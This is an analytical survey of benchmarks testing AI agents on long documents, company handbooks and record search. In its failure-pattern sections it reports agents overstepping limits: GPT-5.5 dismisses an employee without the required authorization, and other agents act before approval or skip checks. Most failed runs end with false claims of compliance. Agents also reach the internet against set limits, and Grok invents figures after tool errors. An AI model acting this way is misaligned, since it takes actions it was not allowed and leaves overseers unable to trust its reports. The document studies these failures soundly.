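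The lists covered 94.4% of the specification criteria, which the model had not seen. Even with the list, GPT-5.1 failed almost 72% of tasks. Some of these failures involved content errors, and a task with 20 criteria can easily include a rule that the list missed. But the model also broke rules that it could evidently find. For example, the list and the checks raised the share of criteria met for rules about order or sequence only from 68.4% to 74.6%.

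### What the grading does to the scores

GPT-5.1 grades every answer on CL-bench, including its own. It is given the criteria and the answer but not the supplied text, so it can't detect when a criterion is mistaken. Dou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max regrade answers, and both agreed with GPT-5.1 more than 90% of the time, with no noticeable sign that GPT-5.1 favoured its own answers. Human annotators who reviewed 100 graded answers also put its grading accuracy above 90%.

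Those figures overstate how reliable the judging is. About 83% of answers fail, so a judge that failed every answer would agree with GPT-5.1 on about 83% of them. *CL-bench Life* reports a fairer measure, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Its pairs of judge models scored between 0.71 and 0.77. That is good enough to separate a model that scores 24% from one that scores 13%, but not to rank models one percentage point apart.

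Strict grading, which fails an answer for missing any criterion, lowers scores a great deal. Most of GPT-5.1's failed answers missed more than one criterion, although Zhong and colleagues describe most of them as near-misses because the model met 76.01% of individual criteria overall. Only 281 tasks, about a fifth of all failures, failed by a single criterion, and the averages imply that a failed answer met about 64% of its criteria. Allowing one miss per task would raise the score to about 37%.

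Some criteria have little to do with understanding the text. In one task, a user supplied data on an electron spiralling through a magnetic field and asked for the angle at which it had entered. GPT-5.2 calculated the angle correctly but failed because it did not explain its assumption about the direction of the field or give units for the positions. The instructions called for a brief justification of derived values, so the criterion about the assumption isn't arbitrary, but a user who wanted only the angle would have been satisfied.

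Format errors appear in 33–46% of failed answers, depending on the model. An answer can have more than one type of error, so that range doesn't show how many failed on format alone. A wrong format can be as bad as a wrong fact when an agent's output feeds another program, but it usually matters less to a person, so the solve rate probably understates how useful the answers would be to human readers.

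CL-bench also has no human baseline. The experts who wrote its texts couldn't serve as unbiased test-takers, and outsiders might lack the background to understand the texts. Nobody knows whether a careful professional with a few hours would meet every criterion in 90% of tasks or in 50%.

### Everyday records instead of manuals

Most CL-bench texts are orderly. *CL-bench Life* instead uses group chats, personal notes, revision histories, bank statements and fitness logs. It has 405 tasks with an average of 13.2 criteria each, and the grading is as strict as in CL-bench. As in CL-bench, few tasks were solved without the supplied text. GPT-5.4 solved 19.3% of tasks with the records and 1.7% without them.

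That 19.3% was the best score among ten models in April 2026, and the average was 13.8%. besthub.dev's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?* reports a later round with twelve models, in which GPT-5.5 led with 22.2% and the average was 14.5%. The everyday tasks seem harder than CL-bench's. GPT-5.4 at its highest setting solved about 22% of them, compared with 27.9% on CL-bench, and DeepSeek V3.2 solved 9.5%, compared with 13.2%.

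The mix of errors changed more than the scores. The share of DeepSeek V3.2's failures in which it ignored the material fell from 66.1% on CL-bench to 39.1%, while the share in which it misused the material rose from 60.0% to 83.1%. Format errors fell from 38.4% to 15.3%. If the labels mean the same thing in both studies, the shift is probably because a chat or a bank statement contains few standing rules to overlook, and the difficulty is in combining the records.

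One user had lost income after an injury and asked GPT-5.4 to find the largest recurring drain on her savings in four months of bank statements. The model correctly identified convenience stores rather than gambling or subscriptions. But it got every monthly total wrong, partly because it included withdrawals from cash machines in the shops. The criteria also listed acceptable totals that included those withdrawals, but the model's totals didn't match those either. It also speculated about her habits, though she had told it to stick to the documents.

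Partial success was common. GPT-5.4 met at least 60% of the criteria on about 77% of tasks, four times its score under strict grading. Looser thresholds raised the models' scores but barely changed their ranking.

Length had less effect than it did on CL-bench. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4 did best on records longer than 32,000 tokens, at 23.1%, so it is less likely that length alone caused the decline on CL-bench. The type of record mattered more. GPT-5.4 solved 30.4% of tasks about group conversations and meetings but only 10.4% of those about self-tracking data such as workout logs, where the answer depends on a trend that has to be inferred from many entries.

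In group conversations, the most frequent error was confusion about who held authority. One task concerned a Slack channel (a workplace chat) where three colleagues, Alice, Brenda and Clara, answered questions about recipes and gardening. Alice had created the channel and set its working rules, so Gemini 3.1 Pro took her for the senior member and treated Clara as her subordinate. In fact Clara made the final decisions, but a reader could learn this only by following how the group settled its questions.

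## HANDBOOK.md and work governed by a long company handbook

In the group chat that misled Gemini 3.1 Pro, nobody had written down who made the final decisions. Companies usually record this in a handbook, where an employee who gets an unusual request can look up who may approve it. An agent doing office work also needs to look this up, usually without a reminder in the request.

### τ-bench and its short, shared policies

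*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of work under a written policy. It came from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, and had agents serve simulated customers of an online shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). GPT-4 played the customer from a script that the agent couldn't see. The agent had tools to look up and change orders or bookings, and it received the policy in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation begins. A program then compared the final database with the one correct outcome and checked that the agent had told the customer any figures the task required.

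Under the shop's policy, an agent can exchange items in an order only once, so it has to collect the full list of items first. When a customer wanted to exchange two items, GPT-4o exchanged one straight away and then could not exchange the other.

As a control, Yao and colleagues also ran the tasks with the policy deleted from the prompt. GPT-4o's score on the shop tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, because the shop's rules were close to common sense. On the airline tasks, where baggage allowances depend on membership tier and cabin, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The weaker GPT-3.5 fell only from 10.8% to 9.6% on the airline tasks, so it had apparently made little use of the policy.

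Surge AI puts the policies at three to five pages, and all the tasks in a domain share the same one. Panavas and colleagues argue that repeated exposure can therefore replace reading. A model retains nothing between runs, so the exposure has to happen in training. The tasks and policies have been public since 2024, and a developer that trained its model on the shop tasks would expose it to the same rules 115 times. The model might then pass without being given the policy, and a control run on GPT-4o can't rule that out for later models.

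τ-bench also introduced a measure of reliability, pass^k, which is the chance that *k* separate attempts at a task all succeed. If a task has *n* attempts, of which *c* succeed, the estimate is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

averaged over tasks, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

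Requiring every attempt to succeed still separates newer models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) describes 507 business workflows in a similar style, with customers, tools and a policy. On single attempts, Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% and Kimi K3 passed 57.4%. When all 20 attempts had to succeed, Claude Opus 5 scored 47.5% and Kimi K3 scored 17.6%.

### How HANDBOOK.md is built

Surge AI, which sells training environments for AI agents, released HANDBOOK.md in June 2026. The accompanying paper, by Panavas and colleagues at the company, gives results from July. The benchmark has 65 tasks set in ten fictional companies in finance, HR, insurance, logistics and medical billing.

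Experts in each field wrote ten base handbooks by adapting real policies, and every task has its own altered version of a handbook. One version might accept a lab result for six months and another for twelve, or two versions might name different people who can approve a dismissal. The builders wrote the grading criteria for the altered text.

The handbooks run from 20 to 124 pages, with a median of 37. Each is a PDF, Word or HTML file among the company's other files, so the agent has to find it and extract the text. Some of the other files are out of date, and in two tasks they include a superseded copy of the handbook. The agent also has simulated email, Slack, a calendar, the ticket tracker Jira and an online shop. Every task provides all 82 tools, so the agent can't tell from the list which ones matter. The request is typically about 50 words, and may be only to handle the day's unread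 emails according to the handbook.

The median handbook is about 15,000 tokens long and the longest is about 79,000. Current models almost always find single facts in texts of that size. The harness passes on files of up to a megabyte in full, so it doesn't cut the handbook off.

It is harder to combine the rules and keep using them. In one HR handbook with 19 sections, a procedure in section 12 can depend on an authority named in section 4, a deadline in section 9 and a template in section 18. The agent has to apply all of these over runs that average about 17 steps and 30 tool calls.

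A separate small program grades each of the 824 criteria by inspecting the company's files, mailboxes, tickets and calendars after the run. Of these criteria, 592 check that something required happened, and the other 232 (28%) check that something forbidden did not happen, such as a request reaching an insurer.

### Scheduling three exit interviews

One of the HR tasks is set at the fictional Crestwood University. Jennifer Alexander asks the agent to put exit interviews in Nicole's calendar for every departing employee who needs one. She thinks an intern's earlier attempt may have missed someone. The agent needs six sources:

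| Source | What the agent has to get from it |
|---|---|
| The 41-page handbook | Who needs an interview and how to schedule one |
| Jira, with 17 tickets | Who is leaving |
| An email from Nicole | Changes to the handbook's procedure |
| Replies from employees | When they are unavailable |
| Jennifer's request | Nothing today or tomorrow |
| Nicole's calendar, with 283 events | Free slots |

Nicole wrote the handbook, and Jennifer says her email takes priority over it wherever the two conflict. An agent that followed the handbook exactly would therefore fail. This makes the task a better test of reading than one in which the handbook always takes priority, because the agent has to work out which text has authority on each point.

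The correct result is three new events: James Smith on 12 February from 3:30 to 4:30 pm, Teresa Romero on 13 February from 9:00 to 9:30 am, and Gabriel Tran on 20 February from 2:00 to 2:30 pm. Three of the eight criteria check for these. A fourth requires the calendar to contain exactly 286 events, the original 283 plus three, so scheduling an interview for someone who didn't need one would fail the run. The remaining four check that the mailbox, the list of tickets, the comments on the three employees' tickets, and those employees' rows in the staff roster are unchanged.

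These checks are strict in some places and loose in others. An agent that emailed the three employees to confirm their times would fail. Many managers would welcome that email, although Jennifer did say she only needed the scheduling done. The calendar check only counts events, so an agent could move one of Nicole's existing meetings to free a slot and still leave the count at 286.

An agent that did nothing would meet four of the eight criteria, since it would leave the mail, tickets, comments and roster alone. The average share of criteria met would therefore overstate how well a passive agent did, which is a good reason to require agents to meet all eight.

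### Scores from June to November 2026

When HANDBOOK.md was released in June, the best score was 21.9%, from Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting. Claude Fable 5 raised the best score to 36.2% in July, when the top model from any other developer, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 23.5%. By late November, Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were tied for first at 52.3% on the leaderboard in Surge AI's *Benchmarks*. Claude Fable 5.1 was sixth with 47.1%.

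The order of the top six models means little. Each model has 260 runs, four per task, and even if all the runs were independent, the margin of error would be about six points either way. The rise since June is far too large to be due to chance.

Some of it could come from training on the benchmark. Changing the rules for each task protects against a model that has seen only the base handbooks. But Panavas and colleagues published all 65 tasks, with the altered handbooks and the grading programs, in a format that developers can also use for training. The scores alone don't reveal whether any developer did so. Testing models on new, unpublished variants would help to settle this.

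Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the result, because a benchmark that leading models fail advertises the kind of training environment it sells. Anyone can inspect and run the grading programs, which limits how far that interest could distort the scores.

How the tasks were developed is harder to check from outside. Builders ran models on each task repeatedly and revised the task until they judged the grading fair. They removed criteria that a correct reading of the handbook couldn't satisfy and tightened criteria that a plainly wrong solution could satisfy. This should have caught many errors, but the builders' judgment is still the only standard of fairness, because Panavas and colleagues report no scores for people.

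People might not do well under strict grading either. In *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), professionals took the agent's place in simulated workdays. Without an AI assistant, they met 39.6% of the criteria and fully passed 6.2% of the days. These scores are a lower bound on human performance, because the professionals were new to the company and the clock ran at eight times normal speed. Even so, the results suggest that a strict score of 52.3% could be respectable by human standards.

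Allowing one missed criterion roughly doubled the leading scores in June and changed their order. Claude Opus 4.8 at its default setting scored 18.9% under strict grading, behind GPT-5.5, but about 41% with one miss allowed, which put it well ahead.

Whether that makes it the better choice depends on the criterion. An employer can quickly add a forgotten exit interview, but it can't easily undo an email that gives an insurer or employee false information. Panavas and colleagues don't report how many misses broke a control such as an approval or a hold, so it is unclear how many of the near misses would have been easy to fix.

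The leaderboard gives only the average, and an average of 52.3% also doesn't show how consistent a model is. The model might pass about half the tasks every time and never pass the rest, in which case a company could give it only the tasks it passes. Or it might pass every task about half the time. A task with two successes in four attempts has a pass^2 (the estimated chance of passing twice in a row) of C(2, 2)/C(4, 2), or one in six, so such a model would have a pass^2 of around 17%. On CoworkerBench, where Barres and colleagues report both average and consistency, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run but only 50.0% on all three runs.

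### Four patterns in the failed runs

Panavas and colleagues read failed runs from different models and domains, and found that most fit one of four patterns.

In one pattern, the agent follows an order from someone the handbook does not authorize to give it. Crestwood's handbook allows an involuntary dismissal only with written authorization from the HR director, Nicole Ashford, or the employee relations specialist, Marta Voss. The unread mail includes an order from the vice president of administration, who is neither, to dismiss an employee immediately. The agent should hold the request and escalate it. In all three runs that Surge AI examined, GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal. It filed the ticket, requested final pay, had the employee's access revoked and announced the departure on Slack. At its highest reasoning setting, it searched for the written authorization, found none and still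 dismissed the employee.

This resembles prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, but here the sender is a real executive who lacks the authority. The wording of the task may have contributed, since it required the agent to complete any actions due "within X days" now instead of deferring them. An agent could take that as pressure not to leave anything on hold, but the instruction doesn't override the need for authorization.

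In another pattern, the agent makes the required check and then acts against the result. A finance handbook requires a manager's approval, posted in a particular Slack channel, for any unexplained item above 5,000 dollars. One item of 7,500 dollars has an approval, but the junior analyst who spent the money posted it himself. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged the item, found the message and looked up five Slack profiles to see who had written it. It noted that the account seemed to be the junior analyst's, but then wrongly decided that it belonged to Marcus Vance, the finance controller. It cleared the item and told the real controller that everything above 5,000 dollars had documented approval.

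In other cases, the agent skips the check and proceeds as if it had passed. Gemini 3.5 Flash never opened the pharmacy's lab report, which was one day too old. The collection date was in the filename, `igglevel_09292025.pdf`, so the model could have noticed the problem from a list of files. The handbook prescribed a hold, which the agent should have logged and reported to colleagues in a designated channel, but it did neither. The one-day margin is a little harsh, since the report was 182 days old and some people would call that half a year, but the agent never looked at the date, so it couldn't have accepted the report on that basis.

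In the remaining pattern, the agent claims compliance in its final report regardless of what happened. Nearly all the failed runs ended this way, and the reports often cited the sections the agent had broken. GPT-5.5 described the unauthorized dismissal as completing required actions. Panavas and colleagues call the agent's report the least reliable part of the record.

That matters most to a manager who sees only the report. Successful runs probably end in the same assurance, and if so, the manager can learn almost nothing from it about whether a run succeeded. Even with the best agents on the November leaderboard, the assurance would be wrong nearly half the time on tasks like these.

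Such reports can be false for different reasons, which call for different remedies. In the finance case, Opus 4.8's message to the controller was false because of a mistake the model had already made. The model may have had no sign that anything was wrong, so someone else needed to check the work. In the pharmacy case, Gemini 3.5 Flash had no basis for what it said about the lab report, and training a model to report honestly could help.

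Coding agents make similar claims. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gives agents software assignments in a simulated company, where they have to gather the requirements from colleagues and workplace records. Of the requirements that agents reported as complete, 31% failed their tests. Some of these failures were probably bugs the agent hadn't noticed, so the share of dishonest reports could be much lower.

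### Whether the handbook's influence fades

Panavas and colleagues attribute all four patterns to models treating the handbook as one more source they have looked up, rather than as a standing authority to check each action against. In their view, the handbook's influence declines as turns and tool calls accumulate and other messages compete with it. In failed runs, the model had typically found the handbook, quoted it and acknowledged its authority, so the failures aren't explained by the model not knowing about it.

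Other tests support the idea that instructions weaken over time, including the one in which coding agents dropped a required comment more often with each additional function. The published handbook cases support it less well. GPT-5.5 was looking for the written authorization shortly before it went ahead, so the rule was still guiding its actions. Opus 4.8 remembered the approval rule and its purpose, but forgot the identity of a Slack user it had looked up during the same check.

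Surge AI's June announcement used that run as an example of both an agent ignoring the result of a check and information decaying over a long task. The later paper has no separate pattern for decaying information and adds one for skipped checks. The categories are evidently loose, and neither publication gives the number of runs in each.

Another explanation is that agents are better at acting than at holding back. In the dismissal, finance and pharmacy cases, the right move was to stop. CoworkerBench, whose criteria each require or forbid an action, gives this explanation some support. When Barres and colleagues ran nine models at a lower and a higher reasoning effort, the share of required actions that models carried out rose from 82.1% to 87.5%, which cut failures by 30%. The share of prohibitions they respected rose only from 72.1% to 74.9%, which cut failures by 10%.

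One HANDBOOK.md case closely resembles the finance one. The agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort, works as a programming director at a television station. A network broadcast has displaced an advertiser's show, and the agent must not offer the advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. On one of three simulated days, it waited for that agreement. On the other two, it updated the listings and informed everyone correctly, but made the offer before it had approval.

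If a rule's influence fades, errors should become more common the longer ago the agent read it. If agents are instead biased towards acting, errors should cluster where the right move is to wait, even when the agent has just read the rule. HANDBOOK.md could help distinguish these explanations, because its handbooks vary sixfold in length and its criteria separate required actions from forbidden ones, but Panavas and colleagues don't break down their scores by handbook length or type of criterion. A more direct test would be to repeat the relevant clause to the agent just before it acts.

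Panavas and colleagues also argue that more reasoning won't fix the problem, since the failures persist at the highest reasoning settings. More reasoning raised Opus 4.8's score by 3.0 points, left GPT-5.5's unchanged and lowered GLM 5.2's by 2.7. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the results make a large benefit unlikely for those models. CoworkerBench found roughly the same for prohibitions.

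### Enforcing rules outside the model

For now, Panavas and colleagues recommend that companies enforce their most important rules in software instead of relying on the model to follow them. A software guard can do this by checking the agent's tool calls. When the agent tries to file a dismissal ticket, the guard searches the mailbox for an authorization from Nicole Ashford or Marta Voss and blocks the call if it finds none. It applies the rule the same way on the fortieth step as on the first, however official an email sounds.

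τ-bench had a modest version of this in 2024. If an agent tried to charge a payment method that wasn't on the customer's profile, the tool returned an error. The tools did not enforce the baggage rules, so the agent had to work out for itself how many bags the customer should pay for.

A guard would probably have prevented all three of the wrong actions above. The finance rule requires comparing the person who spent the money with the person who approved it, and the pharmacy rule requires checking a date. Both checks are easy to program once somebody has found the rules in the handbook. Doing this for every rule in a 100-page document is much harder, and Panavas and colleagues say that at such lengths the only option companies can currently deploy is to rely on the model to enforce the rules itself. Guards are therefore more realistic for a few dangerous actions than for the whole handbook.

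Guards also have limits. In the exit-interview task, the handbook's author changed the procedure by email, so a guard built from the handbook would have enforced an outdated rule. Blocking a submission doesn't make the agent log a hold or alert a colleague, and 72% of the benchmark's criteria require something to happen. A guard can also recognise a call that files a ticket much more easily than a sentence in an email that offers an advertiser a slot.

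A company could instead ask another model to review the agent's work. Barres and colleagues tested this by having five models read 446 runs and judge, without seeing the grading criteria, whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five objected to only 22–38% of the failed runs. The models reviewed the two bad days at the television station 30 times and approved them every time. In 19 of those reviews, the model described the unapproved offer and defended it.

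So a reviewer without the criteria tends to make the same misjudgment as the agent. The model that graded the benchmark had a list of what to accept and reject for each point, and it did much better. Its pass-or-fail verdicts matched the agreed view of two human reviewers on 94.7% of 150 runs. In all eight disagreements, it passed a run that they had failed.

### Whole workdays under a handbook

HANDBOOK.md gives an agent one request and nobody to talk to. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) describes a broader test of 56 simulated nine-hour workdays, with a company handbook, nine business systems and 15 simulated colleagues. Besides routine duties, the agent has to keep a project moving across departments when only its colleagues can complete some of the steps. New events arrive during the day and can change what is most urgent. Programs check outcomes, deadlines and prohibited actions, and a day counts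 as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited.

Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. With only 56 days, the gap between the top two could be due to chance, but their lead over most of the other models is too large to be due to chance.

Both leaders scored higher on ORGWorld than on HANDBOOK.md, where Fable 5.2 scored 52.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon 49.8%. The difference doesn't show that a longer day makes a handbook easier to follow, because the two benchmarks use different companies, rules and criteria. A simulated workday might also depend less on obscure clauses than a task built around one. According to Barres and colleagues, the coworkers in ORGWorld speak scripted lines, so they can't improvise a new argument for breaking a rule.

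ORGWorld's headline score is the harder one to interpret as a measure of handbook use, because an agent can lose a day by forgetting a company procedure, missing a deadline or failing to follow up with a colleague.

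## Whether office agents find and open the right records

An agent that misses a record may have searched for it and failed, or may never have looked. A manager who sees only the result can't tell which happened, and the remedies differ. Better search tools and clearer filenames help an agent that searches and fails, but they would not have helped the pharmacy agent, which had the lab report among its files and never opened it.

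A benchmark can test searching with a question whose answer is somewhere in a large collection, which gives the agent an obvious reason to look. When the aim is to test whether agents look at all, it helps to use a small, easy-to-read folder and a prompt that lets the agent decide whether to open it.

### Searching a collection and citing the page

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces MADQA, a set of 2,250 questions that people wrote about 800 PDF files. The files total 18,619 pages and include financial filings, government reports and restaurant menus. One question asks for Minnesota's total excess revenue from building permits from 2014 to 2019. No single document covers the whole period, so the agent has to find two reports and add up figures from both.

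The agent gives an answer and cites the pages it relied on. Annotators had marked the smallest set of pages that supports each answer, and a measure called page F1 compares the two sets. If *P* is the share of cited pages that the annotators marked and *R* is the share of marked pages that the agent cited, then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If an agent needs two pages and cites only one, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its page F1 is 0.67. Document F1 is calculated the same way for whole files. With Google's ready-made file search, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 94.2% on document F1 but 70.1% on page F1, so it often cited the right file but the wrong part of it.

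In a control test without documents, six models guessed the answers from the questions alone and got 11.2% right on average. About 3 percentage points came from lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers, and the other 8 came from memory of public documents.

The best agent ran on Gemini 3 Pro with a search tool that ranks pages by the words they share with the query, and it answered 82.2% of the questions correctly. People using the same tool also scored 82.2%, but people who were given the right pages scored 99.4%. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* concludes from this gap that finding the pages is the main obstacle.

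That follows for the people, who worked under both conditions, but the main results include no model that received the right pages. The agents' own errors were more mixed:

| What went wrong | Share of 3,273 errors |
|---|---|
| Wrong document | 35.7% |
| Right document, wrong page | 23.0% |
| Right page, wrong answer | 28.8% |
| No answer given | 12.6% |

Weak agents account for many of the failed searches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went to the wrong document in only 4.0% of its answers, but it found the right page and still answered wrongly in 8.6%. A better search tool would fix fewer than half of the errors made by an agent like this.

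People also searched more efficiently. They got about half of the questions right after a single query, compared with about 12% for Gemini 3 Pro, which caught up by searching repeatedly. The stronger agents substantially reworded their queries when a search failed. GPT-4.1 Nano barely changed its queries and gave up on 48.2% of the questions.

A Claude model was less accurate when it could write its own code to go through the files than when it used a plain search tool, according to ICML conference slides for *How Agents and Humans Reason Over Document Collections* (Borchmann, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2026). Accuracy was about 70% with the model's own code, at a cost of 850 dollars, compared with about 80% for 45 dollars with the search tool.

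### Scanned pages

Offices also keep old records that exist only as scans, so a word search can't find the text in them. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), from the data company Databricks, has 133 questions about 89,000 pages of US Treasury Bulletins, many of them scanned. Agents running on three leading models of March 2026 averaged 34.1%. The scores are low partly because Databricks left out questions that both of its strongest earlier agents answered correctly.

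Claude Opus 4.6 had trouble both finding the right pages and reading them. It answered 48.1% of the questions correctly when given the whole archive, 60.9% when given only the pages it needed, and 66.9% when software had also converted those pages to clean text. Even then, about a third of its answers were wrong. Models given the converted pages applied the wrong financial formulas or mixed up units.

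*TreasuryQA Bench*, from Veris AI, which builds simulated workplaces for agents, makes the documents harder to access. It uses the archive described in Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2*, a set of 1,435 PDFs of federal accounts from 1793 to 2024. *TreasuryQA Bench* counts 118,524 pages and puts them in a replica of the file-sharing service Dropbox. The PDFs have no machine-readable text, so searches match only filenames. The agent picks a volume and sends a range of pages to Reducto's online reader, which returns the text. The agent has 30 minutes to reply with one exact figure.

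To make the tasks, a script looked for table cells with values confirmed by the table's own totals. AI agents then wrote a question around each figure, a program that computes the answer from the documents, and a list of plausible wrong answers. Other agents, mostly running on Claude Opus 5.5, reread the scans to check the 70 answers. The Veris team reviewed every task, but no accountant or other expert in the field reviewed them.

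One task is to find the combined balance of the states' unemployment accounts on June 30, 1945. The figure is on page 668 of a 766-page volume. One digit is so faint that $6,679,298,407.45 looks like $6,679,296,407.45, but subtracting the accounts' total withdrawals from their total receipts gives the first number, which is correct. Agents reported the correct balance in 11 of 30 attempts and the misread one in 16.

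The error is $2,000 in almost $7 billion, which many graders would accept. When Veris had a language model grade the replies using the same answer key, the model marked 32 wrong answers as correct, most of them one digit off. The benchmark instead uses a program that accepts dollar amounts only if they are within about a dollar of the correct figure.

Each agent tried every task three times:

| Agent | All tasks | Clear scans | Very blurry scans | Tasks solved all three times |
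|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% | 62% | 60% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.0% | 55% | 50% | 45.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.4% | 73% | 25% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.0% | 55% | 37% | 37.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.9% | 54% | 12% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.1% | 40% | 20% | 17.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 27.6% | 40% | 5% | 18.6% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 27.1% | 37% | 7% | 11.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.1% | 21% | 3% | 4.3% |
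| GPT-5.6 Terra | 16.7% | 24% | 3% | 8.6% |

With only 70 tasks, no agent is significantly ahead of the one ranked just below it. The ranking also depends on how many of the scans are clear. GPT-6.1 Sol did best on clear scans, so it might well come first in an office with good copies. The task selection method favours faint figures because those are the ones a table's totals help to determine.

Agents rarely failed because they couldn't find the right volume. The filenames contain the year, and agents typically had a volume open within a minute. The most common cause of failure by far was misreading a digit, which accounted for 36% of the 1,269 failed attempts. The next most common were running out of time and reporting a printed figure that the table's own totals contradict. Using the wrong volume, reading the wrong row and calculating wrongly were each less common. An AI agent assigned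 these causes, and a second check matched its labels on 93% of a sample.

Some of the failures over printed figures are debatable. In seven tasks, the number the Treasury printed conflicts with the rest of its table, and the answer key uses the number implied by the totals. Agents were instructed to ground every figure in the documents, which an agent could take as a reason to report the printed number. Still, an analyst who noticed the conflict would mention it. In 30 failed replies, the agent reported the printed number even though its own check had pointed to the right one.

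Running the agent again or asking a different one would miss many of these errors, and agreement between two agents is weak evidence when both read the same smudged digit. In 72 combinations of agent and task, the agent gave the same wrong number all three times, and 62% of all wrong numbers also came from at least one other agent.

The software around the model also affects scores. On the second version of OfficeQA Pro, five models averaged 26.0% in their developers' own harnesses and 24 points more in Genie, a Databricks agent that works from pages already converted to text. Databricks sells Genie, so the size of the gain deserves some caution, but a gain is consistent with the improvement from clean text in the earlier study. Without Genie, Claude Fable 5 kept trying to convert documents itself and cost an average of $37.36 per attempt at a question. Using Genie reduced that to about a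 ninth, not counting the one-time conversion of the archive.

### Remembered, borrowed and invented figures

The Treasury's figures are public, so a model may have memorized some of them. While building *OfficeQA Pro*, Databricks removed every question that its test models could answer from memory, including one about average bond yields in December 1995. Three newer models working without documents answered fewer than 3% of the remaining questions exactly.

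But they came within 5% of the right answer on 17–24% of the questions, so a grader with a generous tolerance would have credited many remembered answers as if the models had read the documents. The protection against remembered answers also weakens over time, because newer models could answer a few questions that the earlier ones couldn't.

*TreasuryQA Bench* reports no such control. It is protected indirectly, because most answers require a calculation whose result doesn't appear in any document in the archive, and because most of the tasks are private. Agents did about as well on the 55 new questions as on the 15 adapted from Databricks' set, which suggests that having seen those questions gave little advantage.

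Agents could also get figures from outside the archive, because they could reach the internet from the command line even with web search off. Veris audited the 27 passing attempts that had done so and found the 13 that it counted as failures for using outside figures. Those attempts don't show whether an agent can use the archive it was given, although an office might accept a number from a second copy of the same volume.

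The four correct answers from Grok whose figures appear in no tool output are harder to explain. Figures this precise are unlikely to be lucky guesses, so memory is the best explanation, though the traces can't confirm it. These four and the 13 borrowed answers make up 17 of the 844 correct replies (2%), too few to change the overall result.

Grok's wrong answers are more worrying because in 36 of its 210 attempts it gave a number before reading any page, often right after an upload had failed. One reply cited a file that doesn't exist, and another gave the answer as 1234.56.

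Often in these attempts, the agent tried to open a record, the tool returned an error, and the agent answered as if it had succeeded. Such cases don't fit neatly under failing to find a record or not looking for one. The tool was partly at fault, because the description of Reducto's upload function wrongly stated that it accepted files from the agent's own disk. Grok ran into that error 225 times. A careful clerk would report that the file wouldn't open, but the grader gives that reply the same zero as an invented number.

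### Agents that read and then do nothing

In all these tests, the question directs the agent to the records. Kozachek and Srivastava let the agent choose where to look. They built four folders modelled on public-service work: a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and the monitoring of local waterways. Each folder has some introductory files and nine to eleven others, which include matters that need attention, such as a review awaiting a decision or figures that don't agree. A researcher in the relevant field reviewed each folder for plausibility.

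The folder changes only when the agent writes to it, and no colleague replies, so whatever the agent does is its own choice. Ten models each ran 15 times in every folder under four prompts, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns each. Three of the prompts set no task, and the fourth asked for a short file summarizing the directory.

When given no task, the agents opened at least one record in nearly every run, but in 80.3% of these runs they wrote no file and kept going until they ran out of turns or time. Across the whole study, agents spent 27.3% of their turns rereading files.

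The prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing" is a fairer test of whether agents act, and closer to how a busy manager might put it. Kozachek and Srivastava gave it to the models in 600 further runs, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 replacing the older Sonnet 4. Six of the ten models show the range of results:

| Model | Opened a record | Named a pending matter | Worked on one |
|---|---|---|---|
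| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 98.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 53.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 86.7% | 0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Small | 100% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 0% | 0% |

GLM-4.5-Air identified something that needed doing in every run and never did any of it. It must therefore have found the records and understood them, at least in outline. The set-up may partly explain the inaction. The agents had no way to ask a user questions or answer them, and GPT-4.1 mini stated in 81.7% of these runs that it needed an instruction. The study counts those runs as inaction, though in a real office the model might have sent a useful question or a list of open matters.

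Sonnet 4.5 did act, and it was the only model whose files contradicted the records under this prompt. Kozachek and Srivastava's university used the test to choose an assistant for advising applicants. It picked Mistral Small, partly because none of that model's files had contradicted the records. However, Mistral Small wrote very few files, so it had few chances to get anything wrong.

The summary task showed the opposite pattern, with agents usually producing something but opening no record in half of the runs. DeepSeek-V3 finished one summary in three turns, too few to open nine files one by one. The agents failed to look, even though the folder was small and nothing prevented them from opening the files.

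The reading measure is lenient, because an agent that opened only one record file of eleven would count as having read the records. Half of the summary runs failed even this test, which is solid evidence that many agents wrote summaries without reading the records. The high rate in runs without a task shows only that agents opened at least one file.

The measure is weaker still in the generic folder that Kozachek and Srivastava used for comparison, which contains no public-service records. They wanted to know whether a generic test could predict a model's behavior in a particular office. The models that produced most in the generic folder also tended to produce most in the four scenarios, with a rank correlation of 0.79, but the correlation for reading was only 0.19. That low figure may only reflect the small sample, because the measure of reading in the generic folder uses just two files.

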